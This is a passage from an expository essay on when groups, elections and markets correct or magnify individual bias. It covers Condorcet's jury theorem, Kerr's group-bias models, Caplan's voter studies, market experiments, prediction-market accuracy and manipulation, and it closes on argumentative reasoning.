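If a question has only two possible answers, such as whether to convict a defendant, people usually vote instead of averaging. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often the majority would be right. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, assumes that one answer is correct however people vote, and that every voter has the same probability, greater than one half, of choosing it. It also assumes that the voters are independent, so learning that one is right does not change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

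With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right in 21.6 per cent of cases and exactly two are right in 43.2 per cent, so the majority is right in 64.8 per cent. With 11 voters the majority is right in about 75 per cent of cases, and with 101 it is right in 98 per cent. Accuracy rises because the share of correct votes in a large group is almost always close to 60 per cent, and any share above 50 per cent is enough to win. With enough voters, even slight competence is sufficient: if each of 10,001 voters is right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right in about 98 per cent of cases.

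If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same arithmetic shows that a majority vote among 11 people is right in about 25 per cent of cases, and among 101 people in only 2 per cent. People who knew nothing could be right half the time by tossing a coin, so voters who do worse must be following something that misleads them. Shared bias takes this form in a vote between two answers, and adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

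Bottom, Ladha and Miller (2002), in *Propagation of Individual Bias through Group Judgment*, looked for this effect in two experiments on how people use evidence that varies in strength. Under some conditions, people became less accurate as they received more information. Majority rule combined their judgements well on some problems, but it did nothing to reduce their bias on the most difficult ones, where individuals most need help.

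### Votes with a common cause

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it does not make them independent in Condorcet's sense. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) imagine that sunshine makes jurors see the good in a defendant. If the first juror thinks an innocent defendant is innocent, it is slightly more likely that the sun is shining, and therefore that the second juror thinks the same, even if the two have never spoken.

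Evidence is a more important common cause than the weather. Jurors hear the same witnesses, and experts on a panel often read the same studies. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List suggest that jurors share evidence in every courtroom, and argue that this undermines Condorcet's assumption of independence. If somebody planted the fingerprints on a knife, adding a thousand jurors who see the same fingerprints will not reveal it.

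Evidence of this kind increases *r* in the formula for averages. If an air monitor might read too low one year and too high the next, epidemiologists who all rely on it would have no lasting bias, but each year they would all err in the same direction. Correlated random errors like these tend to balance out over many decisions, so distinguishing them from shared bias matters to someone who will consult the same experts about fifty factories. It matters much less to a town making a single decision about closing its steelworks.

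Among trials with the same common causes, such as identical evidence and weather, jurors' remaining errors are independent, provided that the jurors don't influence one another. But for Condorcet's theorem to apply, each juror must then be right more than half the time in every such set of trials, and hardly anyone would believe this of trials in which an honest-looking witness is lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence, because holding more common causes fixed to make independence plausible makes competence less plausible.

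Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90 per cent of trials, and each juror then has a 70 per cent chance of being right. In the other 10 per cent the evidence is misleading, and each juror has only a 30 per cent chance of being right. Overall, a juror is right 66 per cent of the time. If 101 such jurors made their errors independently, their majority would be wrong in fewer than one trial in a thousand. Because they share the same evidence, the majority would be wrong in about one trial in ten, and nearly all of its errors would come in the trials where the evidence is misleading.

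In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann call voter independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Their theorem doesn't require voters to be competent in every case. It requires that, for any given amount, a voter's probability of being right exceeds one half by that amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The trials above meet this condition, since probabilities of 70 per cent are more common than probabilities of 30 per cent. Larger juries then do better, but their accuracy can never exceed the share of trials in which the evidence is good plus half the share in which it points neither way.

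When the condition fails, a small group may be better than a large one. Suppose that 80 per cent of questions are easy, and each voter gets 90 per cent of these right. The rest are hard, and each voter gets only 40 per cent of them right. Overall, a single voter is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of five 86 per cent, and a majority of 101 only 80 per cent. Five people are enough to get nearly every easy question right, so extra voters mostly make the group more reliably wrong about the hard ones. The Santa Fe Institute's *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016) reports that Mirta Galesic and colleagues found that moderately sized groups did best on a mixture of mostly easy tasks and a few difficult ones. Galesic thinks many expert groups face this mixture.

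People who combine forecasts can sometimes correct for shared evidence. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes asking each judge for a forecast and a guess at the average forecast of the others. Suppose some epidemiologists have read only one published study, while others also have their own data, which suggest a greater benefit from closure. Those with extra data will make higher forecasts but expect their colleagues to stay closer to the published figure. If the average forecast is 300 stays and the average guess about the others is 280, the gap indicates that the private data support a higher figure. The method takes three times the average forecast minus twice the average guess, which gives 340.

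This correction depends on some judges having information that others lack. If every epidemiologist had the same prejudice and expected the others to have it too, the two averages would be equal, and the correction would not change the forecast.

### When a group is more biased than its members

Kerr and colleagues compared the bias of groups with that of individuals by subtracting individual bias from group bias. Suppose newspapers publish damaging stories about a defendant, which jurors ought to ignore. Let *b* be the difference the stories make to the proportion of individual jurors who would convict, and *B* the difference they make to the proportion of juries that convict. Relative bias is *B* − *b*, which is positive when juries are more biased than individual jurors.

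To find out when it would be positive, they used a model that the psychologist James Davis had published in 1973. The model covers every way a group could be divided at the start, which for 11 members and two possible verdicts means 12 divisions, from 11–0 to 0–11. For each starting division, a decision rule gives the probability of each final verdict. If groups are random samples of individuals, they could calculate how often each division would occur, apply the rule, and compare group verdicts with individual ones.

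Suppose that the stories raise the proportion of jurors who would convict from 50 to 60 per cent. If the initial majority always wins, the proportion of 11-member juries that convict rises from 50 to about 75 per cent, so a bias of 10 points becomes one of about 25. In a stronger case, the same stories might raise the proportion of jurors who would convict from 80 to 90 per cent. The proportion of juries that convict then rises from 98.8 to almost 100 per cent, a change of about one point, because nearly all of them would have convicted anyway.

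Other decision rules give very different results. In the table, all the juries have 11 members.

| How the jury decides | Juries convicting when jurors go from 50% to 60% | Juries convicting when jurors go from 80% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The majority wins | 50% → 75% | 99% → 100% |
| Each side's chance equals its share of members | 50% → 60% | 80% → 90% |
| Any verdict with a supporter has an equal chance | 50% → 50% | 54% → 66% |
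| One member for acquittal is enough | 0% → 0.4% | 9% → 31% |

Of the four rules, majority rule lets the newspapers change the outcome most in the evenly balanced case and least in the strong one. The last rule nearly eliminates their influence in the balanced case but more than doubles it in the strong one. It also acquits most defendants whatever the newspapers print, so few people would choose it just to limit that influence.

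Kerr and colleagues consider majority rule the most realistic of these rules for matters of judgement, where nobody can demonstrate the right answer, and they cite many experiments in which groups decided roughly this way. Elections can produce the same magnification. In 1992 Bill Clinton led George Bush by six points among American voters but by 37 points in the electoral college, where the leading candidate in a state usually takes all its electors.

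The model also helps explain a well-known experiment that seemed to show that juries correct their members' bias. In 1978 Kaplan and Miller had mock jurors consider an attempted manslaughter trial in which either the defence lawyer or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously. Before discussing the case, jurors thought the defendant guiltier if his own lawyer was the obnoxious one. After ten minutes' discussion in juries of 12, this bias had disappeared. Kaplan thought discussion had turned the jurors' attention to the evidence. But the evidence in these cases was either strong or weak enough to push opinion towards one end of the scale, where majority rule alone would reduce a bias.

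Kerr et al. (1999), in *Bias in jurors vs bias in juries*, tested this explanation by giving people prejudicial publicity about two versions of the same case. As the model predicted, juries were more biased than individual jurors when the conviction rate was moderate and less biased when it was extreme.

Sometimes an answer is so persuasive that a minority can win over the group. This helps if the answer is right, as when one member sees how to solve a sum and shows the others. But a wrong answer can also be persuasive. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment by Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins on the conjunction error, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Of the four-person groups that began with three members right and one wrong, only 42 per cent avoided the error.

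Whether groups are more biased than individuals can also depend on the standard used. Suppose 60 per cent of individuals choose one option and, under majority rule, 75 per cent of groups do too. If that option is correct, the groups are closer to the truth than the individuals. But if unbiased people would split evenly, the groups are more biased, because 75 per cent is farther from an even split.

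The review of experiments in the 1996 paper found fewer than 30 studies, covering 15 kinds of bias, seven of which had only one study each. Groups magnified their members' bias somewhat more often than they reduced it. With so few studies and such varied methods, that count is weak evidence about groups in general. But the arithmetic gives good reason not to expect a single answer from more experiments, because the same ten-point bias can grow or shrink without any change in the people, the rule or the size of the group.

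### Whether voters' mistakes cancel out

Many voters know little about the policies they are choosing between. Some political scientists and economists have argued that this does little harm, because uninformed voters' mistakes cancel out. The economist Bryan Caplan cites several books that make this argument, including *The Rational Public* (1992), by Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro. In his lecture notes, *Systematic Bias Versus the Miracle of Aggregation*, he explains that if ignorant voters' errors are random, the average of millions of their votes behaves as though the electorate were fully informed.

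Suppose 10 per cent of voters know which of two policies is better and the other 90 per cent choose at random. The better policy gets 45 per cent of the vote from those who guess and 10 per cent from those who know, so it wins 55 to 45. In an electorate of millions, chance is extremely unlikely to reverse the result.

But if 60 per cent of the uninformed voters prefer the worse policy, the better one gets 36 per cent of the total vote from them and 46 per cent in all. It loses whenever the uninformed favour the worse one by more than about 56 to 44. The argument therefore holds however many voters are uninformed, provided their shared bias is small.

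Caplan (2006) argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, an essay based on his book of the same name, that voters share a great deal of bias about economics. In one survey he cites, 41 per cent of Americans said that foreign aid was one of the two largest items in the federal budget, while only 14 per cent named Social Security, the public pension scheme. Social Security is one of the largest items, and foreign aid is a very small one. If people were guessing at random, they would not favour the wrong answer so heavily.

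For questions that budget figures can't settle, Caplan compared the public with professional economists, using the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy. Respondents rated "too many immigrants" as a major reason, a minor reason or no reason why the economy was not doing better. Among non-economists, 47 per cent called it a major reason, while 80 per cent of economists said it was no reason at all. In a policy paper also called *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan sorts the public's mistakes into four kinds: underestimating the benefits of markets, underestimating the benefits of dealing with foreigners, judging prosperity by jobs instead of production, and being too pessimistic about the economy.

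Economists are better paid than most people and have safer jobs, so self-interest might explain the gap between their views and the public's. Caplan found that adjusting for income, income growth, job security, gender and race narrowed the gap only slightly. Adjusting for party and ideology widened it slightly, because the typical economist in the survey was a moderate Democrat.

These adjustments cannot rule out a bias that comes from studying economics. Economists have read many of the same textbooks, which could lead them to agree whether or not they are right, as shared evidence can with jurors. Caplan partly answers this by citing research that compares members of the public who do well on tests of political knowledge with demographically similar people who do badly. He says its findings are quite compatible with his own. Most of the well-informed people in such studies are not economists,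 although they may have picked up economists' views from newspapers or at university.

The gap is a problem for the miracle of aggregation even if the economists are wrong. If both groups made only random errors, their average answers to the same factual question would be nearly the same. So where the averages differ on a question that has a correct answer, at least one of these large groups must have a shared bias. Caplan needs to show that the public is biased, but a shared bias in either group is enough to refute the claim that large numbers guarantee accuracy.

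Several of Caplan's critics accused him of bias in turn. Elster and Landemore (2008), in *Ideology and dystopia*, accuse him of favouring markets and experts and of arguing towards conclusions he already held. *Economist-kings?* (2011) criticises Caplan's book for celebrating markets and denigrating democracy just as markets failed around the world and democracies came to the rescue. The financial crisis is a fair reason to doubt that economists' agreement is a reliable standard, but it does not explain the survey answers about foreign aid.

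Another objection is that many big political questions have no right answer, so voters cannot be wrong about them. *Reviewing Caplan’s Reviewers*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, lists this among the "lame counter-arguments" in reviews of the book. The objection is weak when applied to the budget question, which has a right answer in dollars, but stronger when applied to the question about immigrants. Someone could accept every economic forecast about immigration and still want less of it, for example because they value a settled neighbourhood more than extra income. Caplan's survey asked only about the economy, so it cannot show that such a person is mistaken.

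In *Caplan's Republic* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the philosopher Loren Lomasky likens Caplan's book to Plato's attack on democracy 24 centuries earlier. But Caplan would mainly leave more to private choice and markets, not to philosopher-kings, though he also suggests letting a council of economists strike down laws and giving graduates an extra vote.

Caplan's preference for markets follows from his explanation of why voters make the same mistakes. Some false beliefs are comforting, and it feels better, he writes, to blame foreigners for economic trouble than to blame ourselves. People who underestimate the dangers of heavy drinking may ruin their own lives, but people who misjudge immigration lose almost nothing by it, since one vote hardly ever changes an election. Caplan calls this rational irrationality, meaning that people hold themselves to lower standards of evidence when being wrong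 does them little harm. Elster and Landemore call the idea incoherent. One difficulty is that a person who knew that a belief was merely comforting would find it hard to go on believing it. But people can fail to check a belief without realising that it is merely comforting, and they have less reason to check when most of the harm from a mistake will fall on somebody else. If Caplan is right, the same people should judge more carefully when they are spending their own money.

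## Markets: when trade filters individual bias and when it magnifies it

If Caplan is right, markets should be less biased than elections, since a trader who is wrong loses money. Each voter also has only one vote, whereas people who trade more have more effect on the price. A price could therefore be right even if most people share a bias, provided that people without that bias trade more heavily. This weighting also gives more influence to people with more money.

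### Four ways a market might correct mistakes

Traders, like Hayek's brickmakers, may learn from losses that come soon and have an obvious cause. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, review experiments in which trading experience corrected some errors but not others. For example, people who misjudge probabilities tend to keep misjudging them after many rounds of trading.

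Even if nobody learns, losses may drive mistaken traders out and leave people with better judgement to set prices. But this happens only when mistakes are expensive enough to ruin people. A shopper with inconsistent tastes does not go bankrupt, and so stays in the market. In financial markets, mistaken traders who take bigger risks may earn more on average than careful ones. The professionals who survive are not always less biased, either. Fehr and Tyran cite a study by Haigh and List in which traders from the Chicago Board of Trade were more prone than students to let short-term losses put them off a good long-term bet.

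Arbitrage means buying what is underpriced and selling what is overpriced, which pushes prices back towards their proper level. A few well-informed people can do this no matter how many others are mistaken, but they need enough money, the freedom to bet in either direction, and time to wait for the price to correct.

The last mechanism is self-selection, in which people choose how strongly to take part, for example how much to bet. It works only if people who are right tend to be more confident than people who are wrong. If those who are wrong suspect they are wrong and bet little, the price will mostly reflect the views of those who are right.

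### Markets that work with foolish traders

In experiments published from 1962 onwards, the American economist Vernon Smith privately told each buyer what a good was worth to them and each seller what it would cost to supply, then let them call out bids and offers. Prices in these "double auctions" soon settled close to the level at which supply equals demand, although no trader knew the total of either.

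Gode and Sunder (1993) then replaced the people with computer programs that made random bids and offers. The programs' only rule was a budget constraint, which stopped them from buying for more than the good was worth to them or selling for less than it cost. This was enough to raise efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade that the traders achieve, to nearly 100 per cent.

Suppose three buyers value a good at $10, $8 and $4, and three sellers can supply it for $3, $5 and $9. The traders gain the most, $10 in total, if the $10 and $8 buyers buy from the $3 and $5 sellers. The rule prevents any trade that would destroy value, such as a sale by the $9 seller to the $8 buyer. It allows the $9 seller to trade with the $10 buyer, for a gain of only $1. But that trade requires two random numbers to fall between $9 and $10, and the $10 buyer will usually have bought from somebody else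 by then.

Later work has made the result look less general. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates it but finds that it depends on a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules, which let the programs replace old random offers with new ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes that assumption and finds that the budget constraint alone no longer secures efficiency. The double auction still did better than other ways of arranging trades one after another, so market rules matter as well as budget constraints.

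These experiments support Hayek's claim about scattered knowledge more than they support any claim about bias. Smith told his buyers what the good was worth to them, so they could not misjudge it, and the programs had no beliefs that could be wrong.

### When most traders misjudge the odds

Testing for bias requires an asset that people can value only by reasoning that most of them get wrong. Fehr and Tyran describe such an experiment, published by Ganguly, Kagel and Moser in 2000. A security paid 500 francs if a company succeeded and 50 if it failed. Traders knew that 15 per cent of companies succeeded, and that an analyst who was right 80 per cent of the time had predicted success for this one.

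Out of 100 companies, such an analyst would correctly predict success for 12 of the 15 that succeed and wrongly predict it for 17 of the 85 that fail. The chance of success is therefore 12 in 29, or 41 per cent, and the security is worth about 235 francs. Most people overlook how rare success is and put the chance at 80 per cent, which makes the security seem worth 410 francs. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. In cases like this one, where the correct value was below the mistaken one, market prices stayed much closer to the mistaken value.

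In other rounds, 85 per cent of companies succeeded. If the analyst then predicted failure, the same error made people value the security too low, at 140 francs instead of about 314. Prices in these rounds were much closer to the correct value, although most traders still made the error. Each trader had enough cash to buy every unit on the market, so a few who reasoned well could bid up an underpriced security. When it was overpriced, they could sell only the two units they had started with, because they could not sell short (sell borrowed units and buy them back later).

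How many good reasoners a market needs depends on such rules. Kluger and Wyatt tested this with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching doubles the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, but 70 to 80 per cent of people keep their first door. An asset that carries the right to switch should therefore cost twice as much as one without it. In markets of six traders, prices were usually about right if at least two traders understood the problem, but only a quarter of the groups had two.

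### Bubbles

Smith also produced some of the best evidence that markets can go badly wrong. In 1988 he, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams reported experiments with an asset that paid an uncertain dividend at the end of each of 15 periods and was then worthless. If the dividend averages 24 cents and never exceeds 60, the asset's expected value is $3.60 at the start. With five periods left, it will pay $1.20 on average and $3.00 at most. The experimenters told traders the expected value, so nobody had to work it out.

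Prices typically began near or below that value, rose far above it in the middle periods and collapsed towards the end. In some periods they exceeded the most that the remaining dividends could pay. In the example above, such a price would be, say, $3.20 with five periods left. A buyer who paid that and kept the asset would be certain to lose money, but one who resold it for $3.40 would make a profit. Fehr and Tyran point out that anyone who buys at such a price must either be irrational or believe that others are.

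Professional stock traders produced these bubbles as readily as students did. The bubbles disappeared when the same people traded in an identical market for the third time, or when at least a third of the traders had already seen two crashes. This is good evidence that people can learn, although investors outside the laboratory seldom repeat the same boom three times. In a similar experiment by Ackert and colleagues, nine traders could each sell up to five borrowed units, and average prices were very close to the expected value.

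Outside the laboratory, people who recognise a bubble do not always bet against it. Fehr and Tyran cite a survey of American investors in which half thought shares were overvalued during the last two years of the boom that ended in 2000, but only a quarter of that half expected prices to fall. They also cite a history of Hoare's Bank during the South Sea bubble of 1720. The bank knew that South Sea Company shares were overpriced and could have bet on a fall, but it bought them and earned more in two years than in the previous 20.

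### When it pays to follow a mistake

Fehr and Tyran suggest a condition that explains why markets corrected mistakes in some of these experiments and not in others. When actions are strategic substitutes, one person's error gives others a reason to do the opposite, so a few clear-sighted people can undo it. When actions are strategic complements, the error gives others a reason to do the same, so even people who see the mistake will join in. The one-period security is an example of the first case, because someone who pays too little for it leaves a bargain for others to buy. The 15-period asset may be an example of the second, because when someone pays too much for it, others may buy in the hope that the price will rise further.

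Their own experiments test the condition with a game in which four players each represent a firm and choose a price from 1 to 30. A player's best price rises with the average price the others choose. Halfway through the game, the experimenters cut the money supply by two thirds and gave everyone new payoff tables. The average price in equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing their own price, fell from 18 to 6.

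In real terms, nobody was worse off in the new equilibrium. Before the cut, a player who charged 27 while the others averaged 15 earned 600 points, or a real payoff of 40 after dividing by that average. After the cut, the same player's best price was 9, the others averaged 5, and the payoff of 200 points was again worth 40. But someone prone to money illusion, the habit of judging sums of money without considering what they will buy, would think 200 much worse than 600.

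When the tables showed real payoffs, players soon lowered their prices to the new equilibrium. When the tables showed payoffs in points, this took a long time, and players earned roughly half as much as they could have while prices were out of line. To test whether most players had money illusion, Fehr and Tyran had people play the same game with three computers that they knew would respond correctly. Prices then fell very quickly even with the tables in points, so most people had understood the tables. With human partners, they expected others to keep prices high, which made it sensible to keep their own prices high too.

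Averaging preserves the shared bias described in the last section, but this effect magnifies bias, so that a group with few biased members behaves as though most of them were biased.

Fehr and Tyran then changed the game so that a player's best price fell when the others' average rose. They first calculated how long a group of four would take to reach the new equilibrium if three players expected the last round's average to continue and one foresaw the change. Having one player who foresees the change shortens the adjustment from 12 rounds to 11 if the best response is to follow the others, but from 12 to two if it is to do the opposite.

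When people played the game that rewarded doing the opposite of what others did, about 70 per cent moved straight to the new equilibrium. Fehr and Tyran think a mistake costs more in this game, because the other players move away from it, so people take more care. If so, institutions affect how well people reason as well as how their errors combine, which fits Caplan's account of careless voters.

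Real arbitrage often doesn't meet this condition. A fund manager who bets against an overpriced share may see it become more overpriced, and customers who judge the fund by its recent results may withdraw their money before the price falls. The manager may also be unable to know when other traders will start selling, so buying the share for a while may be safer than betting against it.

### How much people bet when they are wrong

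Self-selection is easier to study on its own because it needs neither arbitrage nor repeated trading. In *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) studied it this way in experiments with 2,153 participants, using 15 problems that many people get wrong, such as forecasting compound interest. After answering each problem, most participants joined a group of ten in one of three institutions.

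In the betting market, each person could stake up to 100 points on their own answer, and those who were right shared the pot. In the auction, the five highest bidders each received a bonus only if their answer was correct. In the committee, each person could cast up to 100 votes for their own answer, and everyone's earnings rose with the share of votes for the correct answer. People who doubted their answer could bet, bid or vote less.

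On average, only 28 per cent of answers were right. People who were right bet 65 points on average, and people who were wrong bet 47. In a market of ten people, three of them right, bets of this size would put 37 per cent of the stakes on the right answer, compared with 30 per cent if everyone bet the same amount. To put even half the stakes on the right answer, each of the three would have to bet more than twice as much as each of the other seven.

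The average conceals large differences between problems, as these five examples show.

| Error | What people do | Effect of the institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth bias | Underestimate how fast compound interest adds up | Much reduced |
| Limited iterated reasoning | Stop too soon in problems that need several steps | Much reduced |
| Base-rate neglect | Ignore how common something is to begin with | Barely changed |
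| Correlation neglect | Treat reports that share a source as independent | Barely changed |
| Winner's curse | Forget that a seller who knows an item's value accepts only bids that are high enough | Made worse |

The pattern was much the same in all three institutions, so the kind of error mattered more than the kind of institution. Enke and colleagues had predicted that the important difference would be whether people who were right were also more confident. The correlation between confidence and correctness ran from −0.13, for a problem about why extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, to 0.39, for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is due to come up tails after a run of heads. Across the 15 problems, this correlation strongly predicted how far the institutions reduced each error. Their introduction gives the strength of that relationship as 0.76 to 0.91, but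 the detailed results give 0.76 when different people reported their confidence and took part in the institutions, and 0.93 when the same people did both.

Average overconfidence mattered much less, although people were overconfident about all 15 problems. If everyone in an auction raises their bid by the same amount, the same people still win. Markets have more trouble correcting errors that feel as convincing as the truth. In correlation neglect, for example, a person may count five newspaper reports of one study as five studies. People who made this mistake were about as confident as people who avoided it, so a betting market did little to correct it. This is evidence against the hope that markets will solve the problem juries have with shared evidence.

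Enke and colleagues also asked 38 researchers, mostly specialists in behavioural or experimental economics, to predict the results for some of the problems. The researchers consistently expected more filtering than took place. But the institutions were deliberately simple, with one decision per problem and no chance to learn or to trade against a wrong price. Real markets might therefore filter bias better than these did, or they might do worse where following the crowd is profitable.

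For particular errors, the results support premise 3, that some institutions offset their members' partiality. They don't support premise 5, which extends the argument to questions of value. The experimenters left out biases in people's preferences because such cases usually have no clear right answer, and without one nobody could tell whether the bolder bidders judged better.

### When all the traders want the same result

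The problems in that study gave people little reason to want one answer more than another, but people in a town deciding about its steelworks have hopes and fears about the outcome. Kogan, Schneider and Weber (2021), in *Self-Serving Biases in Beliefs about Collective Outcomes*, tested whether a market corrects wishful thinking. Groups of six worked together on a puzzle, each competing with another group for a prize. Each group then received news about whether it had won, and this news was right two times in three.

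In some sessions the members of a group then traded an asset that paid two Swiss francs if their group had won and nothing if it had lost. On a scale of 0 to 100, the asset was worth 66.7 after good news and 33.3 after bad news, but its average prices were 80.4 and 63.9. Even members of groups that had probably lost priced the asset as if their group had probably won.

Kogan and colleagues conclude that the market, if anything, made the bias worse. Traders did give bad news less weight than people in similar groups without a market. But after bad news, traders put their chance of having won at 47 per cent on average, almost the same as the 46.5 per cent in the groups without a market. The evidence that the market failed to correct wishful thinking is therefore stronger than the evidence that trading increased it.

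The experiment's design left little scope for correction because all six traders belonged to the group they were betting on. If members of the rival group had traded in the same market, they would have hoped for the opposite result, and the two biases might have offset each other. A market in which only steelworkers bet on whether their plant will survive would have the same problem. The price might be more accurate if residents who want the plant closed could trade too, provided both sides had similar amounts to bet.

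### What prediction markets get right

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A market for Taranto could offer a contract that pays €1 if hospital stays for lung disease fall by more than 300 in the three years after the hot area shuts. A price of 60 cents would suggest that traders put the chance at about 60 per cent.

Recent evidence suggests that prediction markets are fairly accurate. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) is mainly about AI traders, but it also reviews research on human markets, including a finding by Diercks and colleagues (2026) that prices on the American exchange Kalshi were at least as accurate as professional forecasts of official inflation and growth figures. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) report in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that on Manifold, which mostly uses play money, events priced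 at about 40 per cent have happened about 40 per cent of the time.

Forecasts that match frequencies in this way are well calibrated, but they may not be informative. If 40 per cent of the events on a site happen, somebody who answers "40 per cent" to every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events are more likely. On a score that also rewards forecasts for distinguishing between events, Manifold did slightly worse than Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit probabilities instead of trading. Traders can also quickly find out how good they are at forecasting inflation, because the figures come out every month, whereas few steelworks close and the effects on health take years to appear.

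A prediction market's accuracy may depend on very few traders. Galanis describes a study by Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) that identified informed traders from the way they traded. They were a small minority, and markets that included them forecast better than markets without them. In that respect, a good prediction market looks more like a way of finding the people worth listening to than a way of pooling what a crowd knows.

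Hayek's argument depends most on how much of what individual traders know ends up in the price. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, measured this in 664 experimental markets where the researchers knew what information each trader held. Prices reflected almost all the information that everybody had, but less than half of what only some traders had. Shachat and Srinivasan (2022), in *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, report a worse failure, with prices uncorrelated with the asset's true value.

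A price that reflects half of people's private information may still guide decisions much better than a minister who has none of it. But these results weaken the case for premise 4, that no single judge can match such an institution. If a market price leaves out more than half of what traders privately know, a judge who questions them well might learn more than the price reflects.

### Why a price cannot contain everything

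*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) describes a theoretical limit on how informative prices can be. Suppose a study of a company costs €10,000. Somebody who pays for it hopes to buy the shares before other people learn the result. If the price always reflected everything that any trader knew, anyone could get the benefit of the study free from the price, and nobody would pay for it. But if nobody paid for studies, the price would contain no such information, and commissioning one would be profitable. A market with perfectly informative prices therefore cannot be in equilibrium when information costs money.

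In their model, the return on an asset has one part that traders can learn for a cost *c* and another that nobody can foresee. The amount of the asset for sale also varies at random, which stops people from working out the learnable part exactly from the price. As more traders pay to become informed, the price reveals more and the advantage of paying shrinks. Traders stop joining the informed group when the advantage just covers the cost. If some traders are then informed and others are not, the squared correlation between the price and the learnable part of the return is

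1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

where *a* measures how much traders dislike risk and *n* is the variance of the learnable part divided by the variance of the unforeseeable part. If *n* is 1 and *ac* is 0.1, the result is 0.78. Halving the cost raises it to 0.89, and it reaches 1 only when information is free. The random variation in supply does not appear in the formula. More of it hides what informed traders know and makes information more profitable, so more people pay for it, until the price reveals exactly as much as before.

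Experiments support the idea that people look for less information when others are already looking. Macrosynergy's *Information inefficiency in market experiments* quotes a 2017 paper by Corgnet, Deck, DeSantis and Porter, in which 240 participants could buy clues about an asset's value. They bought fewer when they learned that others were buying. Prices became more accurate as participants bought more clues, but never came close to the asset's true value. Those who bought more clues helped to make prices more accurate for everyone else, but earned less overall, because they spent more on the clues than they gained in extra trading profit.

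The argument applies to research more than to the local knowledge that interested Hayek. The shipper in his example would learn about half-empty steamers through his work whatever the market did, but a study of dust and lung disease takes money and years. If Taranto relied on a prediction market for its health forecasts, somebody would probably still have to pay epidemiologists.

### Pushing a price on purpose

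People who care about a decision may also trade to influence it. A steelmaker could bet that closing its plant would not reduce hospital stays, to make closure look pointless. Many economists have expected such attempts to fail quickly, because other traders can profit from a false price. When Colin Camerer placed large random bets at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, the effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes of the bets.

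Rasooly and Rozzi ran a similar experiment in 817 markets on Manifold. They pushed the price up by five percentage points in some markets, down by five in others, and left the rest alone. At first the raised and lowered markets were about ten points apart on average. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so other traders had undone only about 44 per cent of the manipulation in two months.

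On Manifold, a program takes the other side of each trade. In the simplest case, it begins with 1,000 "yes" shares and 1,000 "no" shares, and the price of "yes" is the number of "no" shares divided by the total, or 50 per cent. The program keeps the product of the two numbers at one million after each purchase. A trader who spends 106 units of the site's currency gets 201 "yes" shares, which leaves about 905 "yes" and 1,106 "no" and moves the price to 55 per cent. The price stays there until someone else thinks it is worth trading.

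These markets were small, averaging 27 traders when the experimenters placed their bets. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost them more than about $2 to move by five points, so other traders had little to gain by correcting the price. In a later follow-up, they moved prices by four points in markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, with an average bet of $15.72. Other traders again undid part of the manipulation, but a gap remained throughout the roughly one week of recorded prices. A market with millions of dollars at stake would presumably be harder to move, though a market on one town's hospital stays might well be small.

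Markets with more traders recovered faster. After a week, those with at least the median number of traders had undone 33 per cent of the change, compared with 17 per cent in the rest. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, prices can also stay wrong because traders who see a price rise may assume that somebody knows something and raise their own estimates. If everyone adopts the price as their own belief, nobody has a reason to trade against it, and the false price remains permanently. Under this condition it pays to follow a mistake, and traders' estimates lose the independence on which averages and votes depend.

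Market prices recovered more when the same question appeared on Metaculus, where traders could check the price against a separate estimate. After a week, these markets had reversed 47 per cent of the price change, compared with 23 per cent for other markets. Only about 9 per cent of the markets had a matching Metaculus question, and the difference could be due to chance, but it would be expected if prices recover only when some traders have their own reasons for thinking them wrong.

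## Discussion among people who disagree

A price shows traders what other people have concluded, but not why. In a discussion people can give their reasons, and a good reason may persuade someone who would ignore a bare opinion. This gives biased people another way to judge well as a group. If a steelworker looks only for evidence against closing the plant and a parent looks only for evidence in favour, together they may find more than two neutral people who each stop looking early. Neither has to become less biased, but both must be able to recognise a strong argument from the other side.

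### Careless arguers and careful listeners

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved for argument, so that people could persuade others and decide when to be persuaded. Psychologists had long known about confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes and overlooking evidence against it. This habit is a serious defect if reasoning evolved to help people find the truth on their own. On their account, though, a speaker can be lazy and start with a weak argument. It may be enough, and if it isn't, the listener's objection shows what a better one must answer. Listeners need higher standards, because a bad argument could mislead them.

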